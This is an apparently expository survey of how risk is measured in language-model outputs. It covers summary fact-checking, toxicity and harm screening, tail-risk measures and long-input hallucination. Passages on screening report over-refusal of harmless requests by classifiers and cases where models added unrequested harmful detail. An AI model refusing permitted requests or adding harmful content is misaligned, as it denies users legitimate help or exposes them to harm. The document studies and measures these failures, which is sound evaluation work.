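The system first splits the summary into sentences and rewrites them so that each can be checked alone. For example, "It opened in 1899" becomes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899". This step is fairly reliable with current models. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an annotator judged 204 of 206 rewritten sentences accurate.

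Next, the system finds evidence for each summary sentence. A large model can read the whole source if the source is short enough. A small entailment model usually compares the sentence with one source passage at a time, and the system keeps the highest score. This can fail when the evidence is spread across several passages. For example, "Engineers will repair two lifts in three days" is consistent with the news item, but no single sentence of the item supports all of it.

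The entailment model then scores the sentence by the probability that the evidence entails it. Bedi and colleagues instead use GPT-5-mini as a judging model, asking it five times whether the source supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all. They count these verdicts as 1, 0.5 and 0 and take the average. Three verdicts of full support, one of partial support and one of no support give a support score of 0.7.

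Finally, the system combines the sentence scores into one score for the summary, usually by taking the minimum or the mean. The risk score is one minus the result. If two of three sentences have a support of 1 and the third has 0, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If the summary has 20 sentences and only one has a support of 0, the minimum is still 0 but the mean rises to 0.95. With a fixed threshold on the mean, a summary with one unsupported sentence is therefore more likely to pass if it is longer.

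The minimum matches the strict definition, under which one unsupported sentence makes the summary inconsistent, but it also magnifies the checker's mistakes. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects one supported sentence in ten, independently each time. It would then reject 27% of fully supported three-sentence summaries and 57% of eight-sentence ones under the minimum. The mean is much less sensitive to these mistakes.

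### What human labels measure

Most test sets for consistency checkers give each summary a single yes-or-no label, which is supposed to follow the strict rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether the annotators had applied it in *Averaging Bias*. They had five open-weight models judge every sentence in four test sets, combined the verdicts for each summary by minimum and by mean, and measured which result correlated better with the human label.

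On HaluEval, the largest set, with 20,000 summaries, the mean correlated better with the labels than the minimum did for all five judges. For the most accurate judge, the correlation was 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. The mean also did better for all five judges on a second set, but for only three of the five on each of the other two. People seem to accept a summary when most of it is right, but the correlations are low, so neither rule predicts their labels well.

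The judges' mistakes could produce the same pattern, because they hurt the minimum more. Zhang, Feng and Zhou labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that the judges' error rates were between about 10% and 29%, which their proof shows are too low to explain the result. The most direct evidence is that an annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five judges had rejected in summaries labelled "faithful", and confirmed 61 as unsupported. Some of these, especially in HaluEval, were leftover website text, which the original annotators may not have considered an error.

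An operator who chooses a threshold using whole-summary labels may therefore limit only the summaries that are mostly unsupported, while believing the limit covers every summary with an unsupported sentence. These labels also make checkers that average over sentences look better than stricter ones, because the averages agree more closely with the annotators. Both problems can be fixed by labelling each sentence and counting a summary as inconsistent if any sentence is unsupported.

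### How well checkers agree with people

The best current checkers agree with people on most single sentences. In the study of news summaries, GPT-5.5 labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and its label matched the human one for 94% of 880 sentences. Two annotators independently labelled 269 of these sentences and agreed on 87% of them before settling their differences. Such frequent disagreement between people limits how precisely anyone can measure a checker's accuracy.

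Overall agreement can also hide poor detection of errors, because most summary sentences are supported. Bedi and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with those of two clinicians. On 465 sentences from summaries of doctor–patient conversations, GPT-5 and the first clinician agreed on 95%. But GPT-5 caught only 16 of the 32 sentences that the first clinician found unsupported, while the second clinician caught 24.

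On summaries of hospital stays, the clinicians disagreed about most of the errors. The second marked only four of the 12 sentences that the first considered unsupported, though these numbers are small. A checker that accepted every sentence in the conversation summaries would have agreed with the first clinician 93% of the time. An operator should therefore ask what share of unsupported sentences a checker finds and how many supported ones it rejects.

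### Scores that do not check the source

Token probabilities and agreement among samples can also rank summaries. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, tested many such scores on XSum, a set of news articles with reference summaries of about 30 tokens. Two small models wrote the summaries, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The benchmark withholds the most uncertain summaries first and tracks the average quality of the rest. It then computes the prediction rejection ratio:

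PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

Each A is the area under a curve of average quality. The three curves correspond to withholding summaries by the score being tested, at random, and by a perfect ranking. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means withholding summaries at random would have worked better.

The benchmark measures quality in two ways. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the output. AlignScore uses a trained model to judge whether the two texts agree in meaning. The table shows the PRR of four scores for Stable LM:

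| Score | Quality by ROUGE-L | Quality by AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole summary | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Average uncertainty per token | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| Probability with and without the article | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Entropy over sampled summaries | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The third score, conditional pointwise mutual information, did far better than the others under ROUGE-L but was close to useless under AlignScore, so a developer who used only one of these measures could have chosen a poor score. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that the limitations of ROUGE-L explain the gap. Across both models, scores based on several samples generally did best, and most scores based on token probabilities performed near or below chance.

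Both quality measures compare the summary with a reference summary rather than with the article, so neither tests for factual inconsistency as defined here. A summary would count as poor if its facts were well supported by the article but different from those in the reference. Agreement among samples has a similar weakness, since two samples can differ simply by including different facts from the article. The benchmark shows that token probabilities are a poor basis for withholding summaries, at least with small models of this generation. It doesn't include a support score, so it can't show how much better one would do.

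### Withholding summaries or flagging sentences

Bedi and colleagues designed CARE for clinicians who edit a draft before using it, so it flags doubtful sentences and keeps the rest of the summary. They tested it on summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote from five types of source document. GPT-5 labelled each sentence as supported or not, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini supplied the support scores that the system would use in practice.

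CARE flags a sentence if its support score is at or below a threshold. A document has a loss of 1 if any unsupported sentence is left unflagged, and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose the threshold using conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, with a target of 0.15 for the average loss.

For comparison, the researchers used the same procedure to decide when to withhold whole summaries, once with the minimum support and once with the mean. A formula in the paper's appendix gives the second rule as a maximum, but the text and the results both refer to the mean. A maximum would also make little sense, because one well-supported sentence would be enough to release the whole summary.

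| Source document | Sentences flagged by CARE | Summaries withheld (minimum) | Summaries withheld (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 13.7% | 83.6% | 59.3% |
| Hospital notes | 13.5% | 78.8% | 56.8% |
| Radiology findings | 24.4% | 68.1% | 28.7% |
| All notes from a hospital admission | 22.6% | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.7% | 28.5% | 27.5% |

Many of the withheld summaries contained no unsupported sentence. Depending on the document type, the minimum rule withheld 6% to 73% of such summaries, and the mean rule withheld 10% to 44%.

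In one of the paper's worked examples, a summary of a heart patient's visit has 33 sentences, two of them unsupported. CARE flags six, including both unsupported ones. A sentence about scheduling a follow-up appointment has the lowest support score, 0, although GPT-5 labelled it as supported. This judging mistake makes the summary's minimum support 0, while its mean support is 0.87. The two real errors, advice to monitor blood pressure and a statement that a nurse will come to review the patient's medications, count as much under this loss as an invented dose would.

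Withholding compares even less favourably when only the summaries that clinicians receive are counted. A withheld summary has zero loss, so the target of 0.15 limits marginal risk. For the notes from hospital admissions, the minimum rule released about 19% of summaries, and 12% of all summaries were both released and inconsistent. The rule therefore met its target, but roughly two in three released summaries had an unsupported sentence. With CARE, clinicians receive every draft, and about 13% of drafts contain an unsupported sentence that is not flagged.

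A weakness of flagging is that the loss counts a flagged error as caught even if nobody corrects it. In a small study, three clinicians who also co-wrote the paper edited summaries with and without CARE. When they had the flags, they changed 51% of the flagged unsupported sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the study gives no sign that the flags led to more corrections. The guarantee covers what CARE flags but not the accuracy of the final document.

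How many sentences CARE flags also depends on the models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini as the summariser, CARE had to flag 37% to 62% of sentences in the two document types tested. When a judge with 4 billion parameters replaced GPT-5-mini, CARE flagged every sentence, which meets any target but doesn't help the clinician.

The target is defined using GPT-5's labels, which miss some errors that clinicians notice. Bedi and colleagues applied the thresholds to 46 documents that clinicians had labelled, and CARE flagged 73 of the 83 sentences that the clinicians had marked as unsupported. Most of these documents had also been used to set the thresholds, so performance on new ones could be worse. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may also make the same mistakes. In a simulation where GPT-5 failed to label the errors that GPT-5-mini also missed, the loss for the admission notes rose to 27%, almost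 twice the target.

### Omissions need their own loss

A summary can avoid inconsistency by saying very little. The news item fully supports "The Eiffel Tower will close on Monday", but a ticket holder who read only that sentence would not learn about the refund. An empty summary contains no unsupported sentences. If inconsistency is the only loss, a developer who compares two models will prefer the one that leaves more out, and a system that deletes doubtful sentences will seem to improve with every deletion.

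Omissions can also be far more common than unsupported sentences. In 16 hospital records that clinicians checked, GPT-5 marked 14 of 228 summary sentences (6%) as unsupported. It marked 574 source sentences as important and found 279 of them (almost half) missing from the summaries.

Defining an omission requires two labels for each source sentence: whether a good summary should include it, and whether this summary does. Whether the source supports a claim depends only on what the source says, but whether a source sentence is important depends on what the reader needs. Bedi and colleagues have GPT-5 judge importance using a human-written summary, which reflects one person's opinion of what to include. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* instead uses a five-point scale, on which a summary gets the lowest score if it misses most key points and the highest if it leaves out nothing that would change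 the reader's understanding.

For each document, CARE's omission loss is the share of important omitted sentences that it fails to show the clinician, or 0 if nothing important is missing. CARE displays a source sentence only if it passes two thresholds, one for importance and one for how likely it is to be missing from the summary. The system has to choose both thresholds together. When the researchers chose the importance threshold first and then added the other without calibration, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%, because the second test removed sentences that the first had correctly selected.

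With both thresholds chosen together, the average loss stayed below the target of 15%, but the clinician often had to read most of the source:

| Source document | Average share of omissions missed | Source sentences shown | Documents with any omission missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 5.7% | 29.3% | 11.9% |
| Hospital notes | 10.4% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Radiology findings | 2.0% | 26.4% | 2.6% |
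| All notes from a hospital admission | 9.1% | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.4% | 72.2% | 55.9% |

The last column gives the percentage of documents with at least one missed omission, which is what a yes-or-no loss would have measured. For admission notes, CARE shows about 236 of 358 source sentences on average and still misses at least one omission in 94% of documents. A hospital that cannot accept any missed omission would have to show even more sentences, and the clinician would then gain little over reading the original notes.

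Across 75 reviews in the clinician study, clinicians working without CARE identified 50.4% of omissions, while clinicians and CARE together identified 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE displayed, even if the clinician ignored it. With CARE, clinicians highlighted 60.3% of omissions themselves, and the increase from 50.4% could be due to chance. Editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points in both groups. The study therefore shows that CARE can present missing content to clinicians, but not that their finished summaries will include more of it.

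### What abstaining can mean for a summary

Withholding the whole summary makes sense when nobody will review it before use, for example when a system sends summaries straight to patients. If the system abstains, the reader has to read the source instead, which is quick for a radiology report but slow for the notes from a long hospital stay.

Deleting the doubtful sentences keeps more of the summary but can create omissions. In the heart patient's summary, deleting all six flagged sentences would remove both errors, but also four supported sentences about the patient's care, including the one about the follow-up appointment. A system that deletes sentences should therefore measure omissions again afterwards and check that the remaining text still makes sense, since a later sentence may refer to a deleted one.

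Flags avoid that loss of content, but they work only if a reviewer has time to check them and the authority to change the text. Showing the relevant source passage next to each flag would make checking faster. Showing the source is also the only one of these options that helps with omissions, because withholding or deleting text cannot supply a missing fact.

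## Safety screening: when an output is toxic or harmful

A safety screen checks an output against a written policy on what the system must not produce, rather than against a reference answer or source document. The resulting loss behaves differently from a loss for incorrectness.

If a user asks how to disable the brakes on a neighbour's car, an accurate answer would be harmful, like the poison instructions mentioned earlier. The model's confidence doesn't measure this harm. Semantic entropy would be 0 for ten identical sets of brake instructions but high for ten different, harmless bedtime stories.

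A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is at best a minor failure in question answering, but in safety screening it is the right response to a harmful request and has a loss of 0. The same reply to someone who wants to repair their own brakes is useless but harmless, so a loss that measures only harm is also 0.

### What a toxicity score measures

Many researchers have measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic text as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. The service returns a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity and separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats and severe toxicity. It is still available, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December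 31, 2026 as its last day.

This definition of toxicity is about rudeness. A polite explanation of how to disable someone's brakes can be harmful without being toxic in this sense, so a safety screen needs more than a toxicity score.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and describes further problems with it. The public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long reply would not have affected the score.

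Researchers disagree about what a score of 0.7 means. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, takes it to mean that seven out of ten human moderators would call the text toxic. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it as a probability of toxicity, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that the scores do not correspond to agreement among annotators, and that Jigsaw calibrated them on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Real traffic usually contains far fewer. If only the mix of texts differs, the odds that a text is toxic are:

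odds = score / (1 − score) × share toxic / (1 − share toxic)

When 2% of outputs are toxic, a score of 0.7 gives odds of 2.33 × 0.0204 = 0.048, or a probability of about 4.5%. The ranking of outputs doesn't change, so operators can still use their own labelled outputs to find a threshold. A threshold copied from another study may let through far more or far less than intended.

Gehman and colleagues' test set became a common way to measure toxic output. It contains 100,000 prompts, each the first half of a sentence from the web. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective API scores their toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, the toxicity probability was 87% for toxic prompts and 50% for non-toxic ones.

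If every beginning carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of 2.7% per continuation would be enough to produce the second figure, since 1 − 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5. The figure therefore does not mean that half of GPT-3's continuations were toxic. *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, notes that both measures rise with the number of continuations. They suit comparisons between models tested in the same way, but an operator who shows each user one output needs the average loss per output.

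The scores were also less reliable on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, and agreed with the service on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts. Jigsaw also retrained its models without announcing every update. According to Hartmann and colleagues, rescoring the same sentence beginnings with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. An operator who relies on an outside classifier should keep a set of labelled outputs and rescore it regularly, because an update can make the old threshold wrong.

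### Likely harm and severe harm

A toxicity score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity would be. The documentation for the forum software Discourse describes a friendly message that contains a swear word. Perspective's standard toxicity model flags the message, but its severe-toxicity model does not.

To take severity into account, the system can multiply the probability of each kind of harm by its loss and add up the results. Suppose an operator gives a mild insult a loss of 0.05 and advice that could kill someone a loss of 1:

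| Possible harm in the output | Probability | Loss if present | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insult | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Dangerous advice | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the probability withholds the insult and releases the dangerous advice, while a threshold of 0.08 on the expected loss does the reverse. The operator could also set a separate rule for the worst category, such as withholding any output with more than a 1% chance of containing dangerous advice.

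Assigning a loss to each severity grade requires judgement. Many severity scales run from 0 to 3, and dividing the grade by 3 turns it into a loss, but this treats one grade 3 output as no worse than three grade 1 outputs. An operator who disagrees has to choose the losses by hand.

How useful an output is to someone who wants to cause harm is another separate question. *SafeRBench* grades both how harmful an answer is and how practical it is to carry out, each from 0 to 3. Between the smallest and the largest of its seven DeepSeek-R1 models, the harm score fell from 67.6 to 22.9 on a scale normalized to 100, while the practicality score barely changed, from 53.4 to 52.1. Practicality alone isn't a risk, since good safety instructions are practical too, but combined with the harm grade it helps distinguish workable harmful instructions from vague threats.

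The wording score for medical advice in *Beyond Accuracy* is:

score = sum of the weights of the risky phrases / (1 + log(1 + number of tokens))

The author sets the weights by hand. In one test question, a patient with chest tightness and shortness of breath asks whether to wait it out at home. Suppose a 20-token reply tells the patient to go to the emergency room, and that phrase has a weight of 2. With natural logarithms, the reply scores 2/4.04, or 0.49. A reply that blames stress and says the feeling will pass might contain none of the listed phrases and score 0, although it is far more dangerous.

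The same problem affects comparisons between models. The largest of three FLAN-T5 models used urgent wording in 33.5% of its replies, compared with 0.5% for the smallest. Since some of the questions describe possible emergencies, part of this difference may come from the largest model giving better advice.

### Risk in the prompt and risk in the response

A system can screen the prompt, the response or both. Screening the prompt takes less compute because the system can refuse before generating anything, but it only works if harmful responses come from harmful prompts.

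In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) tested how closely the risk of a response is related to the risk of its prompt. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging in severity from safe to high. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt with content filtering switched off. Annotators then graded every prompt and response separately in each category, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high), and each text's highest grade counted as its overall severity.

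The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. The 36% sounds worse than it is, because most of those pairs consist of a safe prompt and a safe response. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Safe response | Harmful response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompt | 364 | 32 | 396 |
| Harmful prompt | 745 | 109 | 854 |

A filter that blocked every harmful prompt would have stopped 77% of the harmful responses. But it would also have blocked 745 requests to which the model gave a safe response, so only 13% of the blocked requests would have led to a harmful response. Some of the safe responses were refusals, so blocking those requests would have made little difference to the user.

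A perfect prompt filter would have missed the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts, in which the model added unrequested harmful detail. Of these, 29 had the lowest harmful grade. The filter would have caught all seven responses with the highest grade, because their prompts were harmful. However, the severity of a prompt was a poor estimate of the severity of its response in this sample. Ordinary users send far fewer harmful prompts than these annotators wrote, so in practice a larger share of harmful responses would probably come from safe prompts.

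How often a harmful prompt leads to a harmful response also depends on the category. When a prompt contained harmful sexual content, the response did too in 25% of cases, compared with 7% to 11% for the other three categories. An operator might therefore want a stricter prompt threshold for sexual content than for hate.

In eight cases, the prompt was harmful and the response was even more harmful. Annotators gave all eight responses the top grade for relevance, so a helpfulness score would not have detected these failures.

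*SafeRBench* measures how much a response changes the estimated risk of a query. It uses Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, to estimate the probability that the query alone is unsafe and the probability that the query and answer together are unsafe, then subtracts the first from the second. If the first is 0.9 and a refusal brings the second down to 0.05, the change is −0.85. The second probability is the more useful risk score for deciding whether to release an answer, because the risk can fall a lot from a very dangerous query and the answer can still be dangerous.

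### Classifiers that apply a written policy

A developer can also give a general-purpose language model a written policy and ask it to grade each text. The policy defines each category and level of severity, usually with examples. To change the rules, the developer edits the policy, whereas a conventional classifier such as Perspective would need new training data.

Hu and colleagues built a grader of this kind from Microsoft's public definitions of harm and compared its grades with the human grades. Each text has four labels, one per category, and a label counts as harmful if its grade is above 0.

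| Grader | Text graded | Harmful flags that were right | Harmful labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | prompts | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | responses | 23% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | prompts | 77% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | responses | 39% | 32% |

Both graders did well on prompts and badly on responses. Overall accuracy is misleading here, as it was with the summary checkers. GPT-5 graded 93% of the response labels correctly, but a grader that called everything safe would have scored 97%.

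An analysis of 329 of the grader's errors on responses traced 47% to educational or explanatory text and 44% to a reaction to individual words. Responses often mention harm in order to prevent it. A refusal may name the crime the user asked about, and advice on suicide prevention has to mention suicide. Adding a few labelled examples to the grader's instructions barely helped. Good results on prompts may not carry over to responses, so an operator who intends to screen responses should test the classifier on labelled responses.

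These errors also weaken the paper's second test, in which six models answered 600 public prompts. The GPT-5 grader supplied all the labels, and it rated the response as more severe than the prompt in 3.5% to 9.7% of cases, depending on the model. If it raised false alarms as often as in the first test, the real rates are lower.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can arise when a grader raises false alarms. The GPT-5 grader raised 3.3 false alarms for every harmful label it found in the responses, so a system that withheld everything the grader flagged would withhold a lot of harmless text.

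As harmful outputs become rarer, a classifier withholds more harmless outputs for each harmful one it stops. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It stops 90 harmful outputs and withholds 495 harmless ones. Using it is worthwhile only if a harmful output is at least 5.5 times as bad as a needless refusal, which is easier to accept for bomb-making instructions than for swearing.

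Marginal risk counts every refusal as zero loss, so it does not penalize a system for refusing harmless requests. The operator has to measure separately what share of harmless requests the system refuses. The test should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a process on my laptop?", because a classifier is likely to get these wrong. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that Hu and colleagues used in their second test, can be used for this.

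The wording of a refusal also affects how useful it is. On Hu and colleagues' relevance scale, a refusal got full marks if it addressed the request and offered a safe alternative. About 3.4% of the responses that reduced severity got the lowest grade, mostly because they were generic refusals. If a classifier wrongly flags a question about brake repair, a reply that suggests a mechanic or the car's manual is still of some use.

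### When an average hides the worst outputs

Suppose two systems each produce ten outputs, with these losses for toxicity:

- System A: 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.12, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15
- System B: 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.80

Both have an average of 0.10, but only System B produced something seriously toxic. Two measures from finance describe this upper end, or tail, of the losses. Value at risk (VaR) at level β is the smallest loss that at least a share β of the outputs do not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − β of the outputs. If Q(u) is the value at risk at level u, then:

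CVaR at level β = (1 / (1 − β)) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from β to 1

With β at 80%, the value at risk is the eighth of the ten losses, and the conditional value at risk is the average of the last two.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VaR at 80% | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| CVaR at 80% | 0.145 | 0.42 |

Value at risk makes System B look safer because it doesn't account for how bad the losses above the cut-off are. Conditional value at risk does, so it is the better choice when rare, severe outputs are the main worry.

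Value at risk and conditional value at risk add information beyond the rate of toxic outputs only when the loss is graded. If the loss is yes or no and 2% of outputs are toxic, the value at risk at 95% is 0 and the conditional value at risk is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, both of which follow from the 2% rate alone.

The responses that Hu and colleagues graded had an average severity of only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 3, but the worst 5% averaged 1.85 and the worst 1% averaged 2.56. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Microsoft's Phi-3 model had an average wording score of 0.36, while its value at risk at 90% was 0.98.

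*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2024) uses these measures to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The method runs every candidate prompt on the same set of user queries and assigns each reply a loss. For each prompt, it uses the sorted losses to compute a curve that is very likely to lie above the true value at risk at every level. The curve's value at β is an upper limit on the value at risk, and its average over levels above β is an upper limit on the conditional value at risk. The operator discards every prompt whose limit is too high and picks the most helpful of the rest.

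In a chatbot experiment, researchers compared 20 prompts on 3,500 queries using Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. They accepted a prompt only if they could be 95% confident that at least 92.5% of its replies would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The prompt with the best average helpfulness failed this test. Its reply at the 92.5th percentile for toxicity told a user to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. The most helpful prompt that passed had a harmless reply at that percentile and refused the roller-coaster question.

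The requirement still allows 7.5% of replies to be arbitrarily toxic. The method also supports a limit on conditional value at risk, which would restrict those replies too. The experiment limited toxicity as scored by a classifier, which may miss polite but dangerous advice. Limiting rare harms also requires a lot of data, because the worst 0.1% of 3,500 replies is only three or four replies.

Zollo and colleagues also tested what happens when users' queries are more hostile than those used to choose the prompt. They reweighted ordinary queries to resemble unscored ones that people had written to provoke harmful replies. Without this reweighting, the limit on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the actual value of 0.00083, so it failed. The reweighted limit held but was almost 19 times the actual value. A median also doesn't measure the worst replies, which are the main concern with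 hostile users.

Prompt Risk Control chooses one prompt for all requests and does not decide which outputs to withhold. An operator could compare candidate thresholds in the same way, by computing the tail measure after the system withholds the outputs that score above each threshold.

### Stopping before the output is finished

Screening the prompt saves computation but gives a poor estimate of whether the response will be harmful. Screening the finished response uses more information, but the model has to generate the whole response first. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, propose deciding whether to abstain during generation. A small probe reads the model's hidden state at every token and estimates the probability that the finished output will be acceptable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system stops and gives a fixed refusal.

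To train the probe, the researchers label each of the model's complete outputs as acceptable or not, then give every partial version of that output the same label. The probe learns to predict from unfinished text whether the final output will be acceptable. The threshold follows Chow's rule, under which the system should stop when the probability of an acceptable output is below 1 − c, where c is the penalty for abstaining.

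Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact probabilities, this rule is never worse on average than applying the same threshold to the prompt alone. The rule can, however, be worse than waiting until a later fixed position, because an output that starts badly may recover.

Most of the paper's experiments concern mathematics, but one tests toxicity. It uses 500 sentence beginnings from RealToxicityPrompts for training and another 500 for testing. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics completed the sentences, and Claude labelled each full sentence as toxic or not.

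When the system abstained on 30% of the 500 test items, it released no toxic sentences. The best of three baselines, which asked the model to assess itself before it started writing, had to abstain on 60% to achieve the same result. The baseline's extra 150 abstentions were therefore all on harmless outputs. If 10% of the outputs would have been toxic, the new method withheld 100 harmless outputs and the baseline withheld 250.

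The comparison favours the new method because all the baselines saw only the prompt. It didn't include a classifier that reads the finished sentence, which is the usual way to screen for toxicity. The experiment therefore shows that reading the output helps, but not how much accuracy the system loses by deciding early. Claude also judged the beginning and the continuation together, so a toxic beginning could get the whole sentence labelled toxic even if the model's continuation was harmless.

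Even with a threshold fixed in advance, finding no toxic sentences among the 350 released would be compatible with a true toxicity rate of up to about 0.9% among released sentences, at 95% confidence. The probe also cannot prioritize a death threat over an insult, because the yes-or-no labels treat them alike.

Stopping early also raises a problem for chatbots that display text as they write it, because the user may already have read the beginning of a harmful reply by the time the estimate falls below the threshold. The operator can delay the display by a sentence or two to give the probe more time, but this makes the chatbot feel slower.

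## Long-context generation: when a long output is hallucinated

Long-context generation covers two tasks that fail in different ways. In the first, a model reads a long input, such as several hundred contracts, and gives a short answer about it. It may miss the evidence, find documents that contradict each other, or make up an answer when it finds none. In the second, a model writes a long output, such as a biography, with dozens of claims that can each be wrong. A long report on several hundred contracts carries both risks.

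### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers call failures in both tasks hallucinations, but they disagree about what the word covers. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any output unfaithful to the supplied context, to earlier reasoning or to facts about the world. Most studies measure something narrower: claims the context doesn't support, false claims, or details the model invented.

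Suppose a museum guide says that a thief took the Mona Lisa in 1912 and that police recovered it in Florence. The theft actually happened in 1911. A model uses the guide to write a long article containing these claims:

| Claim in the article | Unsupported by the guide | False in the world | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theft took place in 1912 | no | yes | no |
| The thief was Vincenzo Peruggia (true, but not in the guide) | yes | no | no |
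| Police recovered the painting in Rome | yes | yes | no |
| A guard named Henri Duval raised the alarm (made up) | yes | yes | yes |

The test for support is the same as the one for factual inconsistency in a summary. It suits a lawyer who needs to know the terms of a set of contracts, even where the contracts contain mistakes. An encyclopedia's claims must be true, so it should use the second definition. The third definition is too narrow for most release decisions because it excludes misreadings, such as writing Rome where the source has Florence. But it is useful for testing, because a tester can ask about something that doesn't exist and count every specific answer as invented.

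### How invention grows with the length of the input

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) ran this kind of test on 35 open-weight models. A program uses templates to turn a database of made-up facts into documents. The database holds every answer, so grading the responses doesn't require a judging model. Some questions ask about entities that appear in no document, or about details that a particular document omits. The model should abstain on these questions, and the fabrication rate is the share that it answers instead.

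Roig tested inputs of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how random the word choice is. Only 11 models could take all three lengths. The table shows six of them and the median of all 11, using each model's best temperature.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
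| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Median of all 11 | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

The median rate hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then almost doubled at 200,000. GLM 4.7 improved at first, so a developer who tested it only up to 128,000 tokens wouldn't have known that it got worse at 200,000. Roig stresses that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but several of the best models weren't tested at that length. GLM 4.5, for example, had the lowest rate at 32,000 tokens (1.2%) and reached 3.2% at 128,000, the longest input it was given.

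A fabrication rate applies only to requests for something that the documents don't contain. If one request in ten is of this kind, a fabrication rate of 41% adds about 4 percentage points to the base risk. An operator therefore needs to know how often users make such requests.

A model's skill at finding facts is a poor predictor of this risk. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions about single documents correctly but failed 53% of the questions that had no answer. A calibration set made up only of answerable questions would miss these failures. Setting the temperature to zero, a common precaution, didn't reliably reduce fabrication. A higher temperature gave a lower fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware.

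The exact rates depend heavily on the test. In an earlier study using the same method, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3 Next fabricated 40.9% of the time at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000. GLM 4.6 collapsed at the longest input in both studies. These results don't transfer directly to real contracts or to the proprietary frontier models of 2026, so an operator should run a similar test on their own documents, at the lengths their users will submit.

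### When the context conflicts with what the model knows

In Roig's test, the documents were always right. In practice, a search system may retrieve a page that is outdated or wrong, and the model may remember a different answer from its training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, built a system called SABER for this situation. It treats the model's memory and the retrieved text as two possible sources, either of which may fail:

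1. The model reasons its way to an answer several times from memory and several times from the retrieved text.
2. The model rereads each piece of reasoning and assesses whether it is likely to lead to the right answer, while the system records the hidden states.
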